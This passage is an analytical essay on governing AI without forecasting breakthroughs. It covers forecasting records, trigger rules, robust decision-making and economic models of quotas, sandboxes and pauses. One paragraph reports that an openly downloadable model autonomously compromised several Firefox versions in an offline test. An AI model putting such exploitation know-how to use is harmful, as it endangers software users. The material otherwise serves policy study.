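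Parliament passed an emergency law within three weeks. It prohibited placing in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation, whatever the laboratory method. Higher courts later decided that the 1990 act had covered cloned embryos after all, given its purpose. The legislators of 1990 had tried to look ahead and banned the technique they could imagine. The emergency law described the act Parliament wanted to prevent, so it needed much less foresight about biology. Britain was also fortunate that nobody had used the gap before Parliament closed it.

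The first draft of the EU's AI Act, which left a gap for general-purpose models, had a similar problem. Even so, "loosely defined" describes AI less well than it did in 2016. Training a frontier model is now a fairly distinct activity that only a few companies can afford. But people use the trained models in as many ways as ever, and the risks from those uses depend on social reaction. Regulators then have to control millions of users instead of the technology, which makes enforcement harder and raises questions of liberty. Parson compares this to attempts to control firearms.

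All of these cases except the research ones allowed some time for correction. Parson himself says that letting an industry expand and cleaning up later counts as success only if nature can tolerate the damage in the meantime without suddenly collapsing. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* warns that when risks spread quickly through connected systems, an early intervention based on poor information might prevent harm that a later, better-informed one might not. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who has the power to stop frontier AI projects, concludes that control over an irreversible decision has to operate before the point of no return.

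For risks like these, Parson recommends acting with less knowledge than regulators usually demand. Governments would sometimes restrict research or particular uses early, accepting that some restrictions will prove excessive. They would need the power to loosen the rules as well as tighten them, and they would have to delegate more decisions, including some about what the rules cover, to expert bodies. Parson admits that this delegation takes authority away from elected legislators. Collingridge would also have worried about the experts themselves, because he thought they were inclined to defend the technologies they had built their careers on. In AI, many of the relevant experts work, or recently worked, for the companies that such a body would regulate.

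## Whether shaping AI requires predicting it

The case for governing AI without forecasting its breakthroughs rests on four premises:

1. A rule can change what developers build without naming the invention, because it changes their costs, their duties or who has to prove what.
2. People know about some dangers before anyone has invented the techniques that will cause them.
3. Warning signs appear early enough for governments to act on them.
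4. Governments and companies can change rules and AI systems before harm becomes irreversible.

Good rules may not be enough because people can't list every danger in advance, so the argument also depends on timely warnings and room to correct mistakes. To test whether warnings come early enough, one would compare the time from the first measurable sign of a dangerous ability to the first serious harm with the time a government needs to respond. Harms that came without any sign, or with signs that only the developer saw, would count against the premise. To test whether correction is possible, one would look at how long it takes to amend a rule or withdraw a system, how much damage happens in the meantime, and which steps are irreversible. There is already a fair amount of evidence on the other two premises.

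### Rules that don't name the invention

The limits on car exhaust that Congress set in 1970 shaped a technology without describing it, and its 1975 fuel-economy standards worked similarly. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don’t Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, describes how Congress created those standards without knowing whether carmakers could meet them. It set targets and left the Department of Transportation and the industry to work out how to reach them. Real-world fuel economy had almost doubled by 2022, though fuel prices probably contributed. The standards also stagnated from 1985 to 2011, so somebody still has to be willing to tighten a rule like this.

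AI rules could work in the same way. If developers have to pay for the damage their systems do, safer designs become cheaper relative to risky ones, whatever those designs turn out to be. The burden of proof also affects what happens when it is unclear whether a model is safe. The release is delayed if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but can go ahead if a regulator has to show that it is dangerous.

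The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, doubts that governments know enough to steer technology. EIG's *AI*, an essay on whether they should try, quotes the inventor of the laser, who called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964. The essay mainly criticizes the proposal to discourage "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity enough to create jobs elsewhere. To identify one, officials would have to predict whether a product will help workers or replace them, how much more productive it will make firms, and what later inventions it will lead to. Mechanical telephone switches would have looked like an obvious example in the 1930s. They put many women operators out of work, and those who found new jobs tended to earn less, but the switches also led to the digital ones behind modern telecommunications.

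This is a convincing argument against choosing between inventions by their expected benefits. It is weaker against a rule that puts a price on a harm, because officials have to recognise the harm but don't have to know which invention will avoid it. They still can't know what useful inventions the rule has prevented. A costly duty may stop a company from making something useful that nobody else thinks of for twenty years.

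A rule also has to reach the people who build the technology, and Macgillivray pointed out that nobody knew whether AI rules would. In 2024, training a leading model from scratch cost more than $100 million, which few organisations could afford. But Vicuna's developers had spent only $300 adapting a publicly available model, and they claimed it performed almost as well as the leading systems of the time. A law can change what OpenAI or Anthropic builds, but it has much less influence over someone who modifies a downloaded model at home. So the premise is sound for frontier developers but gets weaker as capable models spread.

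### Known dangers

Software companies often publish security fixes before the fixes reach users, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Security specialists already knew about this "patch gap", but exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to powerful models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an offline test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. They couldn't reproduce the attack on Chrome. Governments could have reduced this danger by pressing software companies years ago to deliver fixes faster, without foreseeing that language models would exploit the gap.

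But lists of possible harms may miss the worst ones. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI often causes harm through interactions between models, markets, institutions and users, even if none of them is a problem alone. Discrimination and market distortion can arise this way. Rules also change behaviour, so a company may split up or rename a system to avoid a risk category, which moves the harm to places that regulators watch less closely. Paz recommends testing rules in simulations before adopting them and revising them afterwards.

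The premise still holds because it concerns only some dangers, but nobody can say what share of the eventual harm will come from dangers people have already named. Simulations can't settle this because their builders must decide which actors and reactions to include.

Warning about a danger too early can also backfire. In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht thinks safety advocates exaggerated near-term harms in their 2023 campaigns and lost credibility, partly because they hadn't expected companies to provide decent protection against misuse. The advocates could have been right about the danger and still lost credibility by misjudging when it would arrive.

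### Four kinds of foresight

People who disagree about whether policy needs prediction often mean different things by "prediction". It can mean saying when a particular breakthrough will happen, or assuming that a measurable trend will continue at its recent rate. It can also mean describing several possible futures, often without saying how likely each one is, or naming a harm to prevent without saying when it might occur or which technique might cause it.

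Common policies need different kinds:

| Policy | Foresight it needs | What happens if the foresight is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report serious accidents | Naming a hazard, in broad terms | Companies don't report accidents of an unlisted kind |
| Liability for damage | Very little, since courts judge afterwards | The damage may exceed what the company can pay |
| Emergency planning | Naming hazards and describing scenarios | Officials prepare for the wrong emergency |
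| Trigger rule based on a capability test | Naming a hazard, and a trend to set the lead time | Safeguards arrive late |
| Threshold of training compute | A trend linking compute to danger | The rule covers harmless models or misses dangerous ones |
| Pause or exemption with a fixed end date | Something close to dating a breakthrough | It ends too early or lasts too long |

A fixed-term policy can rely on a prediction, though its supporters may not see it as a forecast. The sponsors of the Obernolte–Trahan bill, which would override state laws for three years, were assuming that states wouldn't need the overridden powers during that time, even though the sponsors didn't have to say what AI would be like at the end of it.

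### Predictions hidden in a rule

One objection is that "governing without prediction" still relies on unstated predictions. Someone has to decide which hazards to list, where to set a threshold and how much warning to allow, and each decision involves a view of the future.

The lead time that a trigger rule provides can depend heavily on such a view. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. Suppose that models became dangerous at a score of 200 (an invented figure) and that a regulator needed 18 months to prepare. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by 21 points in that time, so the trigger would need to be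 at 179. A regulator who assumed 6 points a year would have put it at 191 and had less than eight months to prepare.

Claims about what AI can't do are predictions too. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, criticised governments for basing policy on untested assumptions, including that AI has unlimited potential. It countered that current technologies were "inherently limited" in their capacity to replicate human intelligence and might stay ineffectual in some applications for many years. Governments that built policy on that view would have been betting on slow progress. The paper also advised officials to say when they are relying on an unproven assumption and to work out what follows if it is wrong, and that advice has held up better.

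The objection is right that every policy depends on some prediction, but some predictions require much less knowledge than others. In the trigger example, the regulator doesn't have to know who will build the dangerous model, how it will work or in what year it will appear. If progress stops, the trigger never fires and the mistake does little harm, whereas a restriction that starts on a fixed date applies anyway. Officials can also check the assumed rate of progress every few months and change it. A rule is harder to correct if its drafters have hidden the assumption or haven't noticed it.

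### How well people have forecast AI

A forecaster makes an error of timing by describing an event correctly but giving the wrong date. An error of kind is a mistake about what will happen or why.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people, a mix of subject experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are now known. One was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

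The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. Policymakers therefore can't correct forecasts by assuming everything will arrive sooner than forecast. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours those methods. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

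But trends can change. In September 2024 the best model without the reasoning feature scored 132.7 on Epoch's index. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the score would have reached 174 in about the middle of 2031. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached it in November 2026, almost five years earlier. It was also about five months ahead of the newer, faster trend. The record in June was about 162.5, and at 14 points a year it would have reached roughly 168 by November. Bogaart and colleagues call this "just one data point". High scores also don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

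The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its dates several times. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario of AI progress up to 2027. At the time, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level general AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. However, most of the qualitative predictions, such as coding agents that work more like employees, were on schedule.

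By then Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers was 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Under even the group's most aggressive August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors all now expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI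 researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

The new date may be wrong too. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact its most compelling evidence. Naam also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario's figures for the length of task AI models complete are more than 100 times higher than those OpenAI and Google report for their models at work.

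There is also a dispute about what caused the speed-up. In a recent entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. If so, the speed-up could be a one-time increase in the rate of progress, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep increasing that rate. This difference matters more to a regulator than whether the date is 2027 or 2028, because a rule with a fixed lead time may stop working if progress keeps accelerating.

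Mathematics offers a clearer example of researchers being wrong about what would be discovered. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers, called matrices, takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Shpilka (2026) gives an explicit algorithm for it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, formalised in the proof-checking program Lean, that no method can have a lower exponent.

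Experts asked in 2024 when the exponent would reach 2 might have given a range of careful dates. The November proof that the minimum is 9/4 rules out all of them. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is ten times n², although the result has no effect on practical computing.

AI policy can also rest on a wrong forecast of how models will improve. Around 2024, many people expected progress to come mainly from training larger models on more data. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that companies have since made large gains by refining models after the main training run and by letting them use more computing power when they answer. Rules based only on the scale of training are therefore likely to be incomplete. A forecaster could have correctly predicted how capable models would be in 2026 and still have recommended regulating the wrong thing.

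Policies that set dates or lead times are most vulnerable to wrong predictions about when a breakthrough will come, while those that name a technique or rely on a proxy are most vulnerable to wrong predictions about what kind of breakthrough it will be. A rule that describes the harm itself can still work after either error, provided that someone anticipated the harm.

### Betting on one future or planning for several

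Leicht argues that people who work on AI policy should use forecasts much more. Political opportunities are brief, perhaps following the first major misuse of AI or the first visible wave of job losses, so an organisation has to have its proposals and allies ready beforehand. He thinks the safety campaigns of 2023 failed partly because their organisers didn't foresee growing economic interest in AI, political polarisation or the declining precision of compute thresholds. He recommends that each organisation bet on one narrow forecast, so that some will be ready even though others will bet wrongly and become irrelevant. For example, a group that expects mass unemployment first should work with trade unions now, because nobody will believe it cares about workers if it only approaches them after the layoffs.

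Macgillivray takes nearly the opposite view, that policymakers should avoid regulation that depends on a particular answer about AI's cost or direction. Xavier wants public institutions to have arrangements that remain usable whether progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates substantially. The paper cites scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose analysts found too little evidence to rule out any of those paths before 2030. Xavier's proposals include monitoring what AI can do, classifying each use partly by how easily people could reverse an error, agreeing in advance on what would trigger tighter controls, and reviewing the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that the paper doesn't test the framework.

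The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Leicht is mainly advising campaign groups, which have more reason to specialise than legislators do. Leicht relies on the movement as a whole being fairly safe if ten groups make ten different bets, even when nine of them lose. A country has only one national AI law at a time, so it can't spread its bets in the same way, and its legislators have more reason to want a law that works tolerably in several futures.

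Leicht is right that planning for every future can produce proposals that nobody finds urgent. The EIG essay's advice to choose policies that would be "a good idea either way" works well for helping displaced workers, but it is harder to follow when the best policy for one future has serious drawbacks in another. A government that adopted only restrictions that made sense in every scenario would never restrict a danger that appears in only one.

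### Anticipatory governance

The political scientist David Guston and colleagues developed anticipatory governance in the 2000s, largely for nanotechnology. It is a way to prepare for a technology while society can still influence it, without relying on a single forecast. Its three parts are usually called foresight, engagement and integration.

One example is AI agents that shop and sign contracts for their users. In the foresight stage, analysts would describe several ways this could develop: agents might save people time, sellers might learn to manipulate the agents, or most agents might come from one company that favours its own products. The analysts wouldn't judge which was most likely. In the engagement stage, consumers, shopkeepers and lawyers would discuss their worries about these scenarios and add possibilities that the analysts had missed. In the integration stage, social scientists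 and ethicists would work alongside the engineers so that those concerns could affect the design. Engineers might add a spending limit or a record of why the agent chose a product, which are easy to add early on but harder once millions of people depend on the system. The group would then repeat the process as the technology changed.

Engagement partly answers Paz's worry about unlisted harms, because more people contribute to the list. It also responds to Holland Michel's complaint that a narrow set of interests chooses the assumptions behind AI policy. But integration depends on access. Publicly funded university laboratories working on nanotechnology had reasons to welcome social scientists, whereas an AI company may let them in and then ignore them. A few months of public discussion is also a long time when the leading model changes several times a year.

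### Robust decision-making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed a more quantitative method called robust decision-making. Standard analysis starts with the probabilities of different futures and looks for the policy with the best expected result. Robust decision-making starts with the candidate policies and looks for the conditions in which each one fails. Analysts work through these steps:

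1. They agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the available policies, the main uncertainties and a model of how these fit together.
2. They use a computer to run each policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for what the bad results have in common, such as rapid progress combined with late warnings.
4. They change the policies to deal with those weaknesses and run the model again.
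5. They show the decision-makers the remaining trade-offs.

One common measure of failure is regret, the difference between a policy's result in some future and the result of the best available policy in that future. The table below applies it to three policies in three futures. Each invented figure combines harm from AI, the expense of the policy and lost benefits, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Worst regret |
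|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until serious harm occurs | 0 (0) | 30 (15) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Impose strict limits now | 40 (40) | 25 (10) | 20 (0) | 40 |
| Adopt a trigger rule | 10 (10) | 15 (0) | 45 (25) | 25 |

If progress accelerates, for example, strict limits cost 20 and the trigger rule costs 45, so the trigger rule has a regret of 25. This is its highest regret in any future, and it is lower than the highest regret of any other policy. The trigger rule is therefore the robust choice here, even though it is the best policy in only one future.

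This policy is weakest if progress accelerates, so suppose the government improves it by hiring inspectors in advance. This adds 4 to the cost if progress slows or continues, but reduces the cost under acceleration from 45 to 35. The regrets become 14, 0 and 15, so the worst falls from 25 to 15 without anyone having to predict which future will occur.

The answer depends on whether warnings arrive in time. If the original trigger fired late enough to raise its loss under acceleration above 60, its worst-case regret would exceed 40, and strict limits would become the better choice.

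Forecasts can still change the decision. Suppose a government wants the lowest expected cost and considers slower and steady progress equally likely. With the original figures, strict limits beat the trigger rule if the probability of acceleration is above about 44%. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's view would put the probability higher and choose strict limits. The group itself calls for a pause or a deliberate slowing of frontier development. To make this choice, the government needs to judge whether the probability is above or below about 44%, but it doesn't need to know the year of a breakthrough.

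A flaw in ranking policies by their worst regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. For example, a complete ban could be added to the original table, with costs of 100 if progress would have slowed, 60 if it would have continued and 0 if it would have accelerated. The ban's worst regret is 100, so nobody would choose it. But it becomes the best policy under acceleration, which raises the trigger rule's worst regret from 25 to 45. Strict limits still have a worst regret of 40, so they now rank first. Analysts can guard against this by repeating the comparison without each doubtful option.

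The choice of futures is harder to check. If the table included a future in which AI kills everyone unless limits are strict, strict limits would be the best choice almost regardless of their drawbacks. Leaving that future out means treating it as too unlikely to affect the decision. Computers can run thousands of variations on the futures people give them, but people still have to decide whether to include this one.

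## What economic models say about limits set under ignorance

Robust decision-making compares policies across many futures, but a simple version of it ignores how a developer will respond to each policy. This matters because the developer usually knows more about the technology than the regulator does. A developer that finds a danger may keep quiet about it, and the regulator may not know whether the developer's tests could have found one. Some economists have worked out which rule does best when the regulator knows less than the developer, and their main answer is a hard quota, a fixed limit on how far development may go until the regulator raises it.

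### A developer that learns in private

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models one regulator and one developer. The technology is either safe or harmful, and both sides initially believe it is safe with probability μ. A single number, l, measures how far the developer has taken it. For AI, this could be the computing power used to train the largest model. Development is irreversible because people can't unlearn how to build something. For any given belief about safety, the developer wants to go further than the regulator does, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm.

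The developer may learn the truth about safety immediately, slowly as the level rises, or never. The regulator sees the level but not what the developer has learned, and it doesn't know how likely each way of learning is. It can charge the developer an amount that depends on where development stops, and a charge that nobody would pay works as a ban.

The regulator compares rules by the lowest average payoff it could get from each, across all the ways the developer might learn about the technology. The best rule is the one whose lowest payoff is highest. This comparison varies only what the developer finds out, and doesn't assume the technology is more likely to be harmful than the two sides believed at the start.

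Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed fee plus a hard quota gives the best possible guarantee. The developer pays the fee to take part, pays nothing more for each further step, and must stop at the quota. The proof relies on what happens on either side of that limit:

1. If the developer stops early, it has become pessimistic. The regulator is more cautious, so it would also want to stop if it knew what the developer knew.
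2. If the developer reaches the quota, it has to stop whatever it believes, so its private optimism can't do any damage.
3. Learning can therefore only improve on the result the regulator would get if the developer learned nothing. No rule can guarantee more than that, because the adversary could always choose no learning.

### Where the limit sits

In one of the paper's examples, developing a technology to level l is worth l if it is safe. If it is harmful, the developer loses exp(C·l), where C sets how fast the harm grows. The developer bears only a share β of the total loss, so society loses exp(C·l)/β.

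With belief μ, one more unit of development brings the developer an expected benefit of μ and an expected loss of (1−μ)·C·exp(C·l). The developer wants to stop where the two are equal, at l = (1/C)·ln(μ/((1−μ)C)). The regulator counts the whole loss, so its ideal stopping point is lower by ln(1/β)/C. The table uses C = 1 and β = 1/3.

| Belief that the technology is safe | Developer's ideal level | Regulator's ideal level | Quota in the 2024 theorem |
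|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.85 | 2.25 |

The quota in the last column is higher than the regulator would otherwise like because the 2024 version counts the fee as a gain to the regulator. The regulator therefore sets the quota that maximizes its and the developer's combined payoff, in effect accepting some extra danger in return for revenue. At a belief of 0.90, the fee is about 1.00, which is everything the developer expects to gain by going to 1.50 instead of not starting.

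In a November 2025 revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo leave tax revenue out of the regulator's payoff, reasoning that the government could return the money. The limit then equals the regulator's own ideal, 1.10 or 1.85, and no fee is needed. The revised limit also doesn't depend on the developer's share of the loss. It gives the best guarantee against any developer less cautious than the regulator.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem removes the need to predict what a developer will learn, but the regulator still needs a value for μ, so it must judge how dangerous the technology is to begin with. If its belief fell from 0.90 to 0.75, its ideal level in the example would fall from 1.10 to zero, which is a ban. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that forecasters' estimates of extreme risks from AI differ by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

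### Weak optimism

Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term weak optimism for a belief that would lead the developer to continue but the regulator to stop. In the example, a developer at level 1.10 wants to continue if its belief is above 0.75, while the regulator wants it to continue only above 0.90, so any belief between those figures is weak optimism. The regulator can't find out which kind of optimism a developer has by asking, because any developer that wants to continue has an incentive to sound confident.

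A developer's weak optimism can build up when disasters are rare and severe. Each step without a disaster is some evidence of safety, so the developer becomes a little more confident and takes another. The worst case for the regulator is when the evidence is only just good enough to keep the developer going.

Suppose there is no limit and both sides start at 0.90. The developer learns nothing until level 2.20, its own ideal. After that, if the technology is harmful, bad news arrives just often enough that its absence justifies each further step. A harmful technology has about a 45% chance of reaching level 3 without being found out, and about a 6% chance of reaching level 5. The chance falls, but the damage grows just as fast, so the developer's expected loss from each extra unit of development stays at 0.9. The expected benefit is also 0.9, so the developer is barely willing to continue.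 Society's expected loss is three times as large, at 2.7, which leaves it worse off by 1.8 per unit. If development could go as far as level 10, society's expected payoff would be about −15, compared with 0.09 under a limit at 1.10.

A linear tax, which charges the same amount for every unit, doesn't reliably prevent this. A tax of 0.6 per unit makes a developer with a belief of 0.90 stop at exactly 1.10, but it is the right tax only for that belief. At 0.99 the developer goes to 3.66, while the regulator would stop at 3.50. Even this small gap matters because the harm grows exponentially, and under the same sort of learning society eventually loses about 0.18 for each further unit. A tax of two-thirds or more would stop these losses from mounting, but the regulator can work that out only if it knows that the developer bears a third of the loss. If it can't rule out a developer that bears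 much less, no linear tax is guaranteed to stop the losses from mounting.

This worst case depends on the assumption that the developer gets either conclusive bad news or no news. A developer that had many small accidents before a large one, as airlines do, would become pessimistic sooner. The size of the loss also depends on how much the regulator and the developer differ in their aversion to risk. In another of the paper's examples, where the regulator's aversion is set at 2, the worst outcome is bounded if the developer's is 1.6 but gets worse without limit if it is 1.4. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but they defend it here because AI companies commonly argue that they can release systems gradually and learn as they go, and a little learning can leave society worse off than none.

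### Moving the limit

A quota that never moved would hold back a safe technology forever. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore extend the result to a regulator that also learns. The best guarantee then comes from an adaptive quota, which rises or falls with the regulator's own evidence. If public tests raised its belief from 0.90 to 0.95, and it expected to learn nothing more, it would move the limit from 1.10 to 1.85. If it expected the next step to be informative, it might allow that step partly to learn from it. Because development is irreversible, a regulator whose belief falls can stop further work but can't undo what the developer has already done.

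The revised paper calls this rule an adaptive sandbox. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try new products under lighter rules, within limits on time, customers or uses. Britain's financial regulator proposed one in 2015, more than 50 jurisdictions had some version by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. Drug trials work similarly, since a company can give a new drug to more people only after earlier phases go well.

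The formal result supports letting companies experiment freely inside the limit, but not subsidising them, because a company that is paid to continue has less reason to stop when it finds something worrying. Koh and Sanguanmoo connect this to legal scholar Hilary Allen's complaint that financial regulators became promoters of the firms in their sandboxes. They also cite an estimate that Britain's sandbox helped new firms raise 15% more capital, though this doesn't measure safety. Real sandboxes usually offer relief from rules to companies that apply, whereas the sandbox in the theorem sets a limit that no one may cross.

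The regulator also has no reason to abandon an adaptive quota halfway. If a developer stops below the limit, the regulator can infer that it would have stopped too, so the regulator gains nothing by offering better terms. Under other rules that give an equally good guarantee, a later regulator would be tempted to change the terms, and a developer that expected this could hold out for better ones.

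In the original model, people learn only by developing the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning that comes with time, as when a side effect takes years to show. The policy with the best guarantee is then a cap on how far the technology may have developed by each period, which also limits how fast it can grow. The cap still changes with the regulator's evidence. The result also holds if waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe.

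These models don't show where AI's limit should be today. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and scaling them had taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, because a weakly optimistic developer would also point to a record without disasters.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

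Economists disagree about whether caution means going slowly, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn whether a technology is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that this knowledge comes with time. In their model, each of many sectors can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. A disaster may reveal that the technology is harmful, and some of the sectors that switched will then be unable to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the more confident everyone becomes that the technology is safe, however many sectors have switched. The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where the possible damage is lowest.

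Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, in which case it would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that had switched to the new technology would then be unable to switch back, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

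In this model, adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster, because the harm grows with the technology's capabilities. Delay also sacrifices less in the long run when the technology is growing quickly, since most of its benefits lie in the future. But the result holds only when the damage is large enough that society would want to switch back after a disaster, and it doesn't hold at every date. By the model's formula, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years with the faster technology and about 18 with the slower one, although adoption of the faster technology finishes later.

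Those decades are not a timetable for AI. If the average wait for a disaster were two years instead of 20, and everything else in the slower-growth case stayed the same, full adoption would take about 12 years, because people would learn much sooner whether a disaster was coming.

Taxes also do better in this model. A tax tailored to each sector can produce the ideal pattern of adoption, because the regulator knows as much about the danger as the companies do and can calculate the harm they ignore. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if the regulator can't tailor the tax, some version of a sandbox is better than no regulation. Their sandbox lets low-damage sectors adopt the technology freely and keeps high-damage sectors from using it until a set date. Koh and Sanguanmoo's sandbox instead limits how far a developer can take a technology.

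Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that some harms appear only when people use the technology. The more people use a harmful technology, the more likely they are to discover the harm, so they learn nothing by waiting to use it.

Suppose that using AI everywhere is worth 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 3 per period if AI is harmful. The chance of harm is 40%, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Full use then has an expected value of −0.2 in the first period, but it also shows whether AI is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is safe and use can continue, which adds 0.54. Full use is therefore worth 0.34 overall, even though the government expects a loss in the first period.

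This depends on being able to reverse the adoption. If nobody could, full use would be worth −0.38, and it would be best not to start. With a lower chance of harm, 30%, full adoption would still be best if it were reversible, but otherwise the government should begin with only about 60% of uses. So Gans's argument for speed applies to correctable decisions and quickly weakens for decisions that can't be corrected.

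The two economic models suit different AI risks. A laboratory can test whether an AI system helps with making a weapon before anyone uses the system, so delay is useful if people spend the time testing. The effects of a chatbot on teenagers over several years are harder to find out in a laboratory. A government could reasonably allow reversible uses early while limiting development that might cause an irreversible catastrophe.

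### Promising both safety and speed

A government may also want to promise that safety rules won't delay AI too much. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep both a risk ceiling, which limits the danger of catastrophe in any month, and a development deadline, which limits how many months late each new level of capability may arrive. The unknown in this model is how much protection safety research produces.

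The main judgments in Gan's scenario come from the AI Futures Project. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 more months, so the developer has 30 in total.

Without any safety research, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the developer would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. That fits into 30 months if the estimate of research productivity is right. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no rule can satisfy both commitments.

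The developer also needs computing power to build the models, so 57% isn't quite enough. Gan describes a workable plan in which the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. The scenario assumes that its computing power quadruples during that year. Repeating the original path therefore takes an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This plan works if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate. At that minimum, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two.

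A later pause is sometimes better than an immediate one. If research on stronger models is up to three times as productive, and half of what people learn early on stops being useful later, the best time for a 12-month pause is about nine months in. Pausing then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start, so the exact timing matters much less than pausing at some point.

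These figures follow from the assumptions and aren't estimates of the real danger. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Whatever the exact numbers, if safety research might achieve almost nothing, a government can't promise both a strict ceiling and a short delay. It has to find evidence about the research or give up one of the promises.

The models differ mainly in these assumptions:

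| Model | Where knowledge or protection comes from | What the regulator doesn't know | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, quota | Developing the technology | What the developer learns | A hard quota that moves with public evidence |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, speed limit | Development and time | What the developer learns | A cap on how far development may go in each period |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | Whether a disaster is coming | Gradual adoption |
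| Gans | Use | Whether the technology is harmful | Early adoption, if people can reverse it |
| Gan | Safety research | How productive the research is | Safety research before further development, in most cases |

### When the assumptions fail

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can see how far development has gone. It can observe computing power, but a compute threshold measures progress only roughly. In the example with a limit of 1.10, society loses about 0.65 if development goes one unit too far and about 0.33 if it stops one unit too early, so a regulator with a poor measure of progress should set a lower limit. If it has no usable measure, a quota can't work, but weak optimism is still a danger because it comes from the developer's incentives.

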